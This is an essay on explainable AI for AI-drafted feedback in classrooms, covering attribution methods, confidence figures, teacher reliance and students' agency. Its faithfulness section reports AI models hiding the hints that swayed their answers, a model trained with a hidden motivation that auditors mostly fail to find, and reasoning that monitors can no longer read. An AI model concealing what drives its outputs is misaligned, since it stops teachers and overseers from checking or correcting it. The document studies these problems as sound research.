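# Explaining AI-Suggested Responses in Education: Effects on the Self-Knowledge and Agency of Students and Teachers

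## What is being explained when AI suggests a response in a classroom?

Teachers and students now often start from text that an AI system wrote. An AI-suggested response is a reply, comment or mark that the system drafts from a student's answer and that a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods and interfaces for giving people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs. In education, a teacher who knows why the system suggested a comment should be better able to judge it. Researchers also worry about whether the people judging these drafts still know their own abilities, opinions and reasons (self-knowledge) and whether they still make their own decisions (agency).

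Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, sort educational AI by whether it serves learners, teachers or institutions. Suggested responses appear mainly in systems for learners and teachers. In a teacher-focused system, a teacher or tutor sees the draft before any student does. A learner-focused system sends the feedback straight to the student, who may be the only person in a position to question it. Teachers and students can check different things. Teachers usually know the subject but are short of time, while students may have plenty of time but need the feedback because they don't yet know the subject.

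### One wrong sum

Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A system drafts a reply that asks the student to compare 2/5 with 1/2. The system also outputs a diagnosis that the student added the numerators and the denominators as if they were separate whole numbers.

The system is imaginary, but the error is very common. In *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, 62% of fourth-graders and 22% of sixth-graders made it when the denominators differed. Jones reports in *What are the common mistakes when adding fractions?* that only 54% of a nationally representative sample of Year 6 pupils got a similar sum right. The correct answer was 5/6, and a common wrong answer was 3/9.

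A subject explanation is an account of why the student's answer is right or wrong, whoever or whatever gives it. Mr Barton Maths' *Probing Questions*, a set of classroom prompts, contains one for this sum. The student's answer, 2/5, is 0.4, and 1/2 is 0.5, so the student has added a positive number to a half and got less than a half. Converting both fractions to sixths gives the right answer, 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6.

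A system explanation explains why the AI system produced this reply and this diagnosis. It need not mention sixths, and might state only that the answer matched a stored error pattern or that similar answers in the training data carried a certain label.

The diagnosis complicates this division because it is a claim about the student. Barton reports in *Misconception* that some students can defend adding the tops and bottoms of fractions by thinking of test scores. For example, a mark of 1/3 followed by a mark of 1/5 comes to 2/8 across both tests. If 1/2 and 1/3 are test scores, the combined score is 2/5, so a student who thinks this way has correctly answered a different question. For that student, the system's diagnosis is wrong, even though the arithmetic in its reply is right. The reply may not even help, since an overall score should fall below the first test's score when the second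 test goes worse. More additions of the same kind would not show which way a student is thinking, because both ways give the same wrong answer every time, so somebody has to ask the student.

The draft comes with three claims, each of which can be wrong independently of the others. Anyone who knows fractions can check the arithmetic. The student's own account is the best evidence about the diagnosis, though it can also be wrong. Neither the teacher nor the student can check the system explanation by looking at the sum.

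### Having one explanation without the other

A tutoring system can explain a great deal about how it works without addressing the subject it teaches. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) describes a tutor that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, which are puzzles like sudoku where you fill in values without breaking any rule. The tutor tracks how a student uses the buttons and compares the pattern with rules mined from 110 earlier students, whom a clustering algorithm had divided into those who learned more and those who learned less. A student who keeps pressing Reset gets a hint to press it less, along with a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?"

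That button leads to six pages of explanation. One page shows how the system calculates a student's score for a group, dividing the total weight of the rules the student's actions match by the total weight of all the group's rules. In the worked example, the student scores 432/1383, about 0.31, for the lower-learning group and 0/376 for the higher-learning group. Another page ranks the candidate hints, with the one about Reset at 98 and the one about the auto-solve button at 87. A student could follow all of this without learning anything more about constraint satisfaction.

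More often, a response explains the subject but not how the system chose it. The comparison of 2/5 with 1/2 is a good explanation of the subject, but the same words could come from a language model, a hand-written rule, or a lookup table that sends them to everyone who gets a fraction sum wrong. A teacher can't tell which from the words alone. Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education*, point out that feedback is itself a form of explanation and that teachers gave it long before XAI existed. This is probably one reason people confuse the two kinds of explanation, since "the AI explained it" in a classroom nearly always means that the AI explained the subject.

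Even "why did the system send this?" can be understood in two ways. Conati and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come", which is about the process, and "what for", which is about the aim. For the fractions reply, the "how come" answer is that the student's answer matched a pattern, and the "what for" answer is that the student should notice the total has shrunk. A teacher deciding whether to send the draft may care more about the aim, but most of the constraint tutor's explanations cover the process.

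Sometimes the same explanation can be used both to check a system and to teach its subject. *On the Role of Domain Experts in Creating Effective Tutoring Systems* (2025) describes most XAI work as a kind of debugging, used to verify that a system works as expected. If an image classifier labels an insect a wasp and the explanation is that the concept "pinched waist" influenced the decision, an entomologist can confirm that the classifier relies on a relevant feature. The paper proposes using the same methods to generate lessons, since a novice who reads about the pinched waist learns something about wasps. This works only when the system's reasons for its answer are also good reasons. If the classifier had relied on the flower in the background, the explanation would have been just as useful for debugging but would have taught the novice nothing about wasps.

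### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

The technical vocabulary is muddled, which makes papers hard to compare. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed a taxonomy with interpretability as the overarching term.

One branch of interpretability is transparency, which concerns how the model works. A model is *simulatable* if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will converge on a unique solution. The other branch is *post-hoc explanations*, which give useful information about an output without necessarily revealing how the model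 produced it. These can be a written justification, a visualisation, an account of what mattered in cases close to this one, or a set of similar examples.

Anyone can simulate, or work through by hand, a single rule that flags a fraction sum whose numerator and denominator are the sums of the original numerators and denominators. No one can do this with a list of ten thousand such rules, and Lipton denies that rule lists or linear models are inherently interpretable. A large language model has billions of parameters, so it can't be simulated either. If a teacher asks it why it drafted a reply, its answer is a post-hoc text explanation. Lipton warned that text from systems trained to produce such explanations may sound plausible without faithfully reporting what produced the output.

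Lipton's umbrella term is interpretability. Kieser and colleagues originally credited Lipton with a different scheme, in which explainability covers transparency and interpretability. Notes added after publication correct this. The chapter's "explainability" broadly corresponds to Lipton's "interpretability", and the chapter's "interpretability" refers mainly to post-hoc explanations. Kieser and colleagues call the mix-up an oversight, and it is easy to make because official documents use the same words in other ways. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge et al., 2025), a report by a European Commission expert community, treats interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as something active. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, which is now under revision, assigns a question to each term.

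| Source | Transparency | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | How the model works; one branch of interpretability | The umbrella term | Not the umbrella; post-hoc explanations form the second branch |
| Kieser and colleagues, as corrected | Disclosure of technical properties | Mainly post-hoc explanations | The umbrella term |
| Bellas and colleagues | Sharing information on data, model, process, outcome and purpose | How easily people can understand the model; passive | Justifying outputs to end users; active |
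| NIST | "What happened" | "Why", and what the output means to the user | "How" |

Kieser and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean something close to what Bellas and colleagues call "explainability." Lipton advised that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition, and the same applies to claims about explainability and related terms.

For suggested responses, the most important distinction is between disclosure and reasons. System transparency means disclosing how a system works, what its developers trained it on and how accurate it is. (Philosophers of self-knowledge use "transparency" for the unrelated thesis that people find out what they believe by considering what is true.) Explainability is the ability to give people understandable reasons for an output. Interpretability, in Lipton's sense, covers both understanding the mechanism and receiving an explanation after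 the fact.

A school can disclose a lot about an AI system without explaining the reasons for its suggestions. Kieser and colleagues imagine an early-warning system that is 93% accurate on 1,000 students. It flags 80 of them as likely to fail, and only 30 of those do. Publishing these figures is a form of transparency that teachers should want, but a teacher with one flagged student still can't tell from them whether that student is one of the 30.

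### Three kinds of self-knowledge

Knowledge of one's *abilities* is the easiest kind to test. The student who writes 2/5 may feel fine about it, but comfort is a bad guide to ability. *The role of math anxiety*, which is about how well US adults monitor their own fraction arithmetic, cites findings that students report less anxiety when they make whole-number errors than when they make other errors, and more anxiety as they improve. The proper evidence is calibration, which is measured by asking people how sure they are of their answers, scoring the answers, and comparing the two. People must answer without the AI's help, since a mark earned with the draft on screen measures the person and the system together. Feedback can also damage calibration. Khosravi and colleagues warn that a lenient learner model (the system's stored estimate of what a student knows), if students can see it, may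 give them false confidence that collapses in the exam. For teachers, one ability in question is spotting the error unaided, and a test of it would have to withhold the draft.

There is no answer key for checking whether people know their own *opinions and reasons*. The student who was thinking of test scores might read that they treated the numbers as whole numbers, and agree because it sounds right and comes from the tutor. A teacher might approve a draft comment calling an essay's argument thin, then sincerely give thinness as their own reason for the mark, which it may have been. Lipton notes that the processes by which people decide may be distinct from those by which they explain their decisions, as when admissions officers cite "leadership" but discrimination was the actual cause. A confidence score can't detect whether a suggestion changed the reason a person gives. Researchers need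 a record of what the person thought before seeing the suggestion, or a comparison group that saw a different one. They also need to ask whether people noticed any influence.

The last kind is knowledge of *oneself as a learner or teacher*: what one does when stuck, what one can come to do with practice, how one attends to students' work. This involves more than knowing one's current abilities, since a student can know precisely which sums they get wrong and still wrongly believe they could never learn to do them. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which students with low confidence lean on AI, avoid challenges, lose more confidence and lean on it harder. If this is right, students' belief that they cannot learn partly makes itself true. A single laboratory session will miss this effect. Detecting it takes months of observation,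 including of what people do without the tool. Questionnaires on self-efficacy (belief in one's own capability) are of limited use, because a rise in confidence is a gain in self-knowledge only if the confidence is deserved.

### Agency

Agency is the capacity to make one's own informed choices and act on them, including the choice to reject a suggestion. Definitions in the education literature differ mostly in emphasis. Favero and colleagues stress self-regulation and critical thinking, while Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) add meaningful control and influence over the course of events. Their *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, the report of a June 2025 workshop in Germany, sets out four conceptions of where agency comes from when AI is involved.

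Under *human oversight*, agency depends on people keeping authority over the system. The teacher reads the fractions reply before it goes out, which is called having a human in the loop. The report adds conditions that an approval button alone does not meet. One is that people's responsibilities should match their actual capacity for control. This condition is not met if a teacher is responsible for two hundred drafts but has time to read only twenty. The participants judged oversight necessary but not sufficient.

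*AI-human complementarity* focuses on how AI and people divide the work. The system might draft one reply for the whole-number student and another for the test-score student, then leave the choice to the teacher, who can ask the student. *AI competencies* bases agency on learned skills, above all knowing when to trust an output and when to challenge or override it. Motivation also matters, since a teacher who could catch the wrong diagnosis may not bother.

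*Relational emergence* is the hardest of the four to define. On this view, agency belongs to the whole arrangement of people, tools, routines and institutions, not to any one person alone. A student's power to contest the diagnosis depends on whether the software lets them object and whether anyone reads the objection. Kieser and colleagues similarly argue that students should be able to see and modify the system's model of them.

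These conceptions can lead to different conclusions about the same classroom. Suppose a school lets AI send routine feedback on fractions without review, and the teacher spends the saved hour talking with students about fractions. Under a strict reading of oversight, the teacher has lost agency. Viberg and colleagues allow that this kind of automation could increase the teacher's agency, even if some tasks have no human oversight.

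They also differ on how much explanation people need. Oversight seems to require a lot. On the competencies view, no system can be explainable to users at every level of AI literacy, so people must learn to act sensibly around opaque ones. When the workshop debated the choice, participants noted that humans are black boxes too and decided to pursue both approaches, with the amount of explanation depending on the user and the purpose. They were more definite about tutoring systems, saying that teachers should clearly understand how the AI generates its feedback and whether it draws on their own materials.

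## What can an explanation show, and is it true of the system?

A teacher who asks how a system arrived at its feedback might get a list of numbers, a "what if" statement, some highlighted sentences, a confidence score, or a paragraph that the system wrote about its own output. These explanations differ in what they report and what they leave out. They also differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, and even a clear and plausible explanation can be wrong about the system.

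### Dividing up an essay's score

Feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for the output. SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

Suppose an essay scorer uses only two features, evidence and length. A short baseline essay that cites little evidence scores 50 points. Good evidence alone raises the score to 62, and extra length alone raises it to 58. A student's essay with both scores 80, 30 points above the baseline. How many of those 30 points come from the evidence?

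Adding evidence to the baseline essay is worth 12 points, but adding it to an essay that is already long is worth 22. Shapley's solution is to average over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The bracket is what feature *i* adds to the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes before *i*. Two features can arrive in only two orders, so each order counts for half:

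- Evidence: ½ × (62 − 50) + ½ × (80 − 58) = 6 + 11 = 17
- Length: ½ × (58 − 50) + ½ × (80 − 62) = 4 + 9 = 13

The two credits add up to the full 30 points, as Shapley credits always do, but they don't show that 10 of those points appear only when an essay has both evidence and length. Evidence alone is worth 12 points and length alone is worth 8, and the formula splits the other 10 equally between them.

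The result shows what moved the score, but not whether length should count. Two teachers who accept the same arithmetic might still disagree about the 13 points for length, with one seeing a fault in the scorer and the other a fair reward for developing an argument. The 17 points for evidence don't show that the student understood it, either. If the scorer measures evidence by counting quotations, a student who pasted in four quotations without reading them would get the same credit.

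The credits also depend on choices that a teacher never sees. The formula requires the essay's score "without" its length, but every essay has a length, so the software has to substitute a value, such as the average length in the training data. A different substitute can give different credits. Larger models also have too many groups of features to score in practice. With 45 features there are about 35 trillion groups, so SHAP software usually estimates the credits from a sample.

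### Different methods give different answers

LIME, the other well-known attribution method, explains a model's prediction for a single case by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour near that case. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that use 45 features of a student's behaviour in the first five weeks of an online course, such as how regularly they study and how they use the video controls, to predict whether they will pass. LIME makes altered copies of one student's record and runs the model on each copy. It then fits the formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the real record most heavily, and reports the formula's weights as the explanation. The explanation therefore describes the formula, and is true of the model only to the extent that the formula imitates the model well near that student.

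In the essay scorer example, LIME's result depends on how it weights four versions of the essay, which have both features, only evidence, only length, or neither. If it weights all four equally, it gives 17 points to evidence and 13 to length, the same as Shapley. If it gives almost no weight to the version with neither feature, which is the least like the real essay, it gives 22 to evidence and 18 to length. These are the points the essay would lose if only that feature were removed. They add up to 40 instead of 30 because the 10 points that require both features are counted twice.

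A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Swamy and colleagues used two such methods. The Contrastive Explanation Method looks for what must be present and what must be absent for the prediction to stay the same. MC-LIME changes the features that LIME picked out, first one at a time, then in pairs and so on, until the prediction flips.

Suppose the pass mark for the essay is 60. The essay would still pass with 62 without its length, but would fail with 58 without its evidence. The shortest counterfactual explanation is that the essay would have failed without its evidence, which leaves out length. If the pass mark were 70, losing either feature would make the essay fail, and the software would have to show both reasons or pick one.

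| Method | Evidence | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 17 points | 13 points |
| LIME, counting all four versions equally | 17 points | 13 points |
| LIME, almost ignoring the version with neither feature | 22 points | 18 points |
| Counterfactual, pass mark 60 | Essay fails without it | Not mentioned |
| Counterfactual, pass mark 70 | Essay fails without it | Essay fails without it |

Every row is correct, since each method measures something slightly different about the same scorer. But a teacher who sees only one row can't know that. A company that wanted to play down the role of length could choose the fourth row without stating anything false.

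Students and teachers may like counterfactuals best because they sound like advice. But counterfactuals describe what would change the prediction, which may depend on signs of learning rather than learning itself. If a model predicts that students who watch videos regularly will pass, a student could improve the prediction by regularly leaving videos running without watching them. *iLLuMinaTE* examined whether its explanations would lead students to useful actions, but Swamy and colleagues simulated the performance gains from the actions students chose and did not measure whether students learned more.

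Real explanation methods also disagree. Swamy's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, compared five of them and found that they systematically disagreed about the same students and the same models. There is no four-line table of scores here from which to work out why. Swamy asked expert educators which explanations to trust, and they disagreed too. They may not have been able to settle the matter anyway, because knowing how students learn doesn't tell you which clicks a neural network responded to.

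Swamy responded mainly by building models that are interpretable from the start, instead of using methods that approximate a model after the fact. One of them, InterpretCC, limits how much of the input it uses for each prediction, so that the explanation can be short. This removes much of the guesswork about the model, but it doesn't settle whether the features it uses are educationally sensible, just as knowing the scorer's exact formula would not settle whether length should count.

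### Highlighted evidence

Some systems highlight parts of a student's text and link them to a rubric (a list of marking criteria). A highlight is quick to read and points to something the teacher can check. However, two quite different processes can produce a highlight.

In one approach, the software calculates which words contributed most to a decision and marks them. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) suggests doing this for a classifier that labels exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. If the marked words are verbs such as "compare" or "justify", the classifier is probably using sensible cues. If its decision depends on the length of the question, something has gone wrong. Marked words are easier to read than numerical attribution scores but have the same limits.

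In the other process, a language model selects a passage and presents it as evidence for a criterion. The teacher can read the passage and judge whether it meets the criterion, but can't tell whether it affected the mark. The model may have produced the mark first and then selected a passage to match.

Both kinds of highlight are poor at showing what is missing. If an essay loses marks because it never considers an objection, or a maths answer loses them because it skips a step, there is no text to highlight. A marked-up page can give the impression that the system assessed the whole answer when the main reason for the mark is something the student didn't write.

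### Confidence, and what 93% accuracy means for one student

A system might also report 85% confidence in a mark. This is useful for deciding which drafts to check first, but it doesn't show what the uncertainty is about. A system could also be very confident in its whole-number diagnosis of the fractions sum even when the student was really thinking of test scores.

A model can also be confident and wrong. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Chen, 2026) examined two small language models and concluded that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside them. Signals from three internal features helped predict whether an answer was correct. When the system used these signals to decide which questions to skip, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, but it answered only 53% of the questions. A school could do something similar by sending the drafts that seem less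 likely to be correct to a teacher, if the teacher has time to review nearly half of all drafts.

People easily confuse confidence in one case with a system's overall record. The imaginary early-warning system that Kieser and colleagues describe, which predicts who will fail a physics exam, shows why they should keep the two apart. These are its results on 1,000 students:

| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam | Total |
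|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to fail | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system was right about 30 + 900 = 930 students, so its accuracy is 93%. But a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 950 students, for an accuracy of 95%. Most of the 93% comes from students who passed and whom the system didn't flag.

Two other figures are more useful to a teacher. *Sensitivity* is the share of failing students that the system caught, which is 30/50, or 60%. The other 20 got no warning, and Kieser and colleagues consider these misses the worst kind of error. *Precision* is the share of flagged students who failed, which is 30/80, or 37.5%. A flag is informative, since only 5% of all students failed, but most flagged students passed.

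The 37.5% figure is an average over the 80 flagged students, so a particular student's chance of failing may be higher or lower. The system is typically more certain about some of them than others. Suppose 20 of the 80 each had a 90% chance of failing and the other 60 each had a 20% chance. About 18 of the first group and 12 of the second would fail, which gives the same 30 failures and the same precision. A teacher who sees only the flag can't tell which group a student belongs to, even though 37.5% is far too low for the first group and nearly twice the actual chance for the second.

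Precision also depends on the share of students who fail, which varies from school to school. If 20% of students failed instead of 5%, and the system still caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged the same share of passing students, its precision would be about 74%. A school that relies on the precision in a supplier's brochure therefore needs to know what share of students failed where the supplier ran the test.

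Kieser and colleagues want developers to estimate the uncertainty of each decision and report it. If the system predicts with high uncertainty that a student will pass, the teacher should take a closer look at that student. This is an improvement on a flag alone, but a well-calibrated 90% risk of failing only means that about nine in ten students with that score fail. The teacher might know something about a particular student that isn't in the system's data, such as that the student found a tutor last week.

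### Rationales written by the language model

Many AI systems now give explanations in ordinary prose. A language model can suggest a mark along with the comment that the essay cites relevant studies but never connects them to its main claim. A teacher can check that comment against the essay, and it may be an excellent subject explanation. It is much harder to establish whether it is also a true system explanation. In the earlier example, a rationale that mentioned the quality of the evidence but left out the length would be unfaithful even if the evidence was excellent.

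Yaacoub and colleagues warn that such rationales can be fluent yet partly incorrect, or inconsistent with the decisions they are supposed to explain. They recommend checking them with a separate classifier. This can catch a question that the model has labelled as harder than it is, but even if the classifier and the model agree on a label, that doesn't show that the model produced it for the stated reason.

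*iLLuMinaTE* uses a language model in a more limited way. LIME or a counterfactual method first calculates what influenced the prediction, and a language model then turns the result into advice. Swamy and colleagues showed the explanations to 114 university students, who preferred them to the output of the usual methods 89.52% of the time. Both sets of explanations combined text and visuals. The students' preference isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful. One version of the prompt includes an instruction to favour causes that are unusual, recent and within the student's control. This is sensible for feedback, but the explanation could leave out the main influence on the prediction because the student can't change it.

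The researchers checked whether the text was faithful to the results of the explanation method. Three experts annotated a sample, and GPT-4o, whose annotations matched theirs about 95% of the time, annotated the rest. This check covers the step from the calculated explanation to the prose. It does not cover the earlier step from the prediction model to the calculated explanation, where Swamy's five methods produced conflicting results.

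#### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see the true reason for a language model's answer, but they can introduce a reason themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. They then read the model's written reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

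Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before they answer, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. An earlier study with the same types of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

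How often the models acknowledged a hint's influence also depended on the type of hint. They did so 53.9% of the time when the hint suggested which answer the user favoured. A teacher could easily give such a hint by accident, for example by pasting in an essay and adding "I was thinking of a C". The model may then return a C with a rationale that doesn't mention the teacher's remark. Young used four-option knowledge questions, so the rate could be quite different for marking essays.

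Young also counted keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, which many products hide, but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. The difference may instead arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the thinking text. The effect is the same for a teacher, who usually sees only the final answer.

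These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The finding that models often leave out real influences is secure enough, but it would be unwise to choose between two products because one scored five points higher.

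The test also exposes bad rationales more reliably than it confirms good ones. A model passes if it mentions the hint, even if the rest of its reasoning is invented, and the test detects only the influences that someone thought to plant. A school could adapt it by asking the model to mark an essay, padding the essay with empty sentences, and asking for a new mark. If the mark goes up and the rationale credits the analysis, the rationale has left out the cause. Checking whether a student's name or dialect influences the mark would take further tests of the same kind.

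#### Predicting the next answer

Perhaps a rationale doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. If it helps a teacher predict what the system will do with the next essay, the teacher has learned something about the system. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, now an old model. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, sometimes with its explanation and sometimes without, and then guessed its answer to a slightly altered question.

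With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, and on average they did help slightly. I think the gap between the two gains matters more, because the volunteers felt they understood the model much better even though they could predict it hardly any better.

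The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped most when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. For example, an explanation that only eligible students get free school lunches helped one volunteer predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Explanations failed when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Some misled volunteers. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this as a sign of how the model would answer about police officers. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. By analogy, "two marks off because no source has a date" should be more useful to a teacher than "the sourcing could be more rigorous", since only the first gives a rule to apply to the next essay.

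The study was small and used factual questions, so it doesn't show how well teachers would do with a marking system. The explanations improved predictions far more when language models replaced the volunteers as judges, which is a reason not to substitute AI judges for people when testing whether an explanation works.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for catching problems than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can mark an essay without writing out steps can still write a rationale afterwards, but that rationale may not describe how it arrived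 at the mark.

Researchers have tested whether a model can detect and report its own internal states by inserting a concept into its internal activity and asking whether it detects anything. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Other factors could account for much of what looked like introspection. Shiller leaves open whether the most advanced models can introspect, since outsiders can't test them directly.

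Another approach is to train models to translate a language model's internal activity into English. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two further copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, so the description has to carry a lot of information about them.

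Researchers have used the method to make real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. In another test, researchers gave a model a hidden motivation. Auditors without the method identified it less than 3% of the time. Auditors with the method did so 12% to 15% of the time, which is a large improvement, but they still failed at least 85% of the time.

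Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong. They sometimes mention phrases that were never in the text, such as "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can catch that error by checking the text, but a similar error about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for general themes and try to confirm their findings by other means. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

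Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training target. Rebuilding an activation requires a description that *identifies* it, and a description can do that without being true. A candidate number similarly lets an exam board find a student's script without describing anything in it. For the Claude models that Anthropic studied, the rebuilt activations captured roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld point out that this figure compares two sets of numbers and doesn't measure how many of the English statements were correct.

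They say the better test is to intervene. In earlier work, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, this test would probably have exposed the error. Researchers can test the translated descriptions in a similar way. One description suggested that a model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description and fed the difference back into the model, the line ended with "mouse" about half the time.

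Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show that an internal state affects the output, but doubt that they show what the state is. If a model is described as believing that someone is testing it, the underlying state might only register that the prompt looks artificial, and the interventions would give the same results either way. Intervening also takes a lot of skilled work for each prompt, so it is impractical as a routine check on classroom feedback.

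A related tool, the *activation oracle*, is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness among the oracles' main problems, and the improved training they tried made the oracles only marginally more capable. It is also hard to tell whether an oracle has read the model's reasoning or only recovered the text of the prompt from the activations and answered from that.

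The oracles' answers also come without any measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of adding one, using models trained to conceal a secret word. When the candidate words could be listed in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each of them. In the fractions example, an auditor could list "whole-number error", "test scores" and "careless slip" and ask which diagnosis the tutoring system had represented when it drafted its reply. A correct answer would identify the system's diagnosis but would not show whether that diagnosis was right about the student.

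## Do explanations help teachers tell good suggestions from bad ones?

Even an accurate explanation of the system helps a teacher only if it improves their decisions about which drafts to use. Most experiments with teachers have tested whether explanations increase their trust in a system. Few have included wrong suggestions to see whether teachers catch them, and the main one that also varied the explanations found no significant gain in accuracy.

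### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Trust is the belief that a system's suggestions are good. Acceptance is how often a person follows them, although some questionnaires use "technology acceptance" to mean willingness to use the tool at all. Appropriate reliance means accepting suggestions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts et al., 2025) calls the two ways of failing at this overreliance (following misleading recommendations) and underreliance (rejecting helpful ones).

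Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, and 80 of them are right. A teacher reviews them first without explanations and then, in a parallel world, with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| All suggestions accepted | 80 | 96 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

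Acceptance rises from 80 to 96, an increase the company selling the system could truthfully advertise. But the number of correct decisions stays at 80, because the teacher accepts eight more right suggestions and eight more wrong ones. Accepting all 100 suggestions unread would have given the same result.

A teacher who rejects a right suggestion has to spend time writing a replacement, but if the teacher accepts a wrong one, a student gets a wrong comment. In this example, the teacher writes eight fewer replacements with explanations, but students get eight more wrong comments.

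The teacher has also become much worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Without explanations, the teacher accepts 87.5% of the right suggestions and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. With explanations, the teacher accepts 97.5% and 90%, a gap of 7.5 points. Accepting suggestions at random would give a gap of about zero. The overall acceptance rate doesn't measure this ability. Without explanations, the teacher accepts half of the wrong suggestions, yet the overall rate is 80%, the same as the share of suggestions that are right.

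To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to know which suggestions are wrong, so they must plant errors or have experts check every item. A trust questionnaire is far easier to run, but trust can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), 59 trainee teachers made 25 predictions of students' final grades with help from an AI system. The trainees never learned whether they or the system had been right, but their trust dropped sharply whenever its prediction differed from theirs. Agreement was of some use as a signal, since the trainees' errors were smaller when the two agreed, but people who trust a system because it agrees with them will trust it least when it could correct their mistakes.

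High trust can accompany bad decisions. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment not specific to education, participants classified samples with help from a biased AI. Those who accepted more of its wrong advice also tended to rate it as more helpful (correlation 0.43).

### Experiments that measured trust

In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) showed 41 practising chemistry teachers recommendations with different kinds of explanation. The teachers found explanations based on the subject domain easier to understand than those based on data. Understanding, trust and acceptance were correlated, which could partly reflect teachers who liked the tool rating it highly on everything. The teachers' views on pedagogy and hopes of a lighter workload also affected whether they would adopt such a tool.

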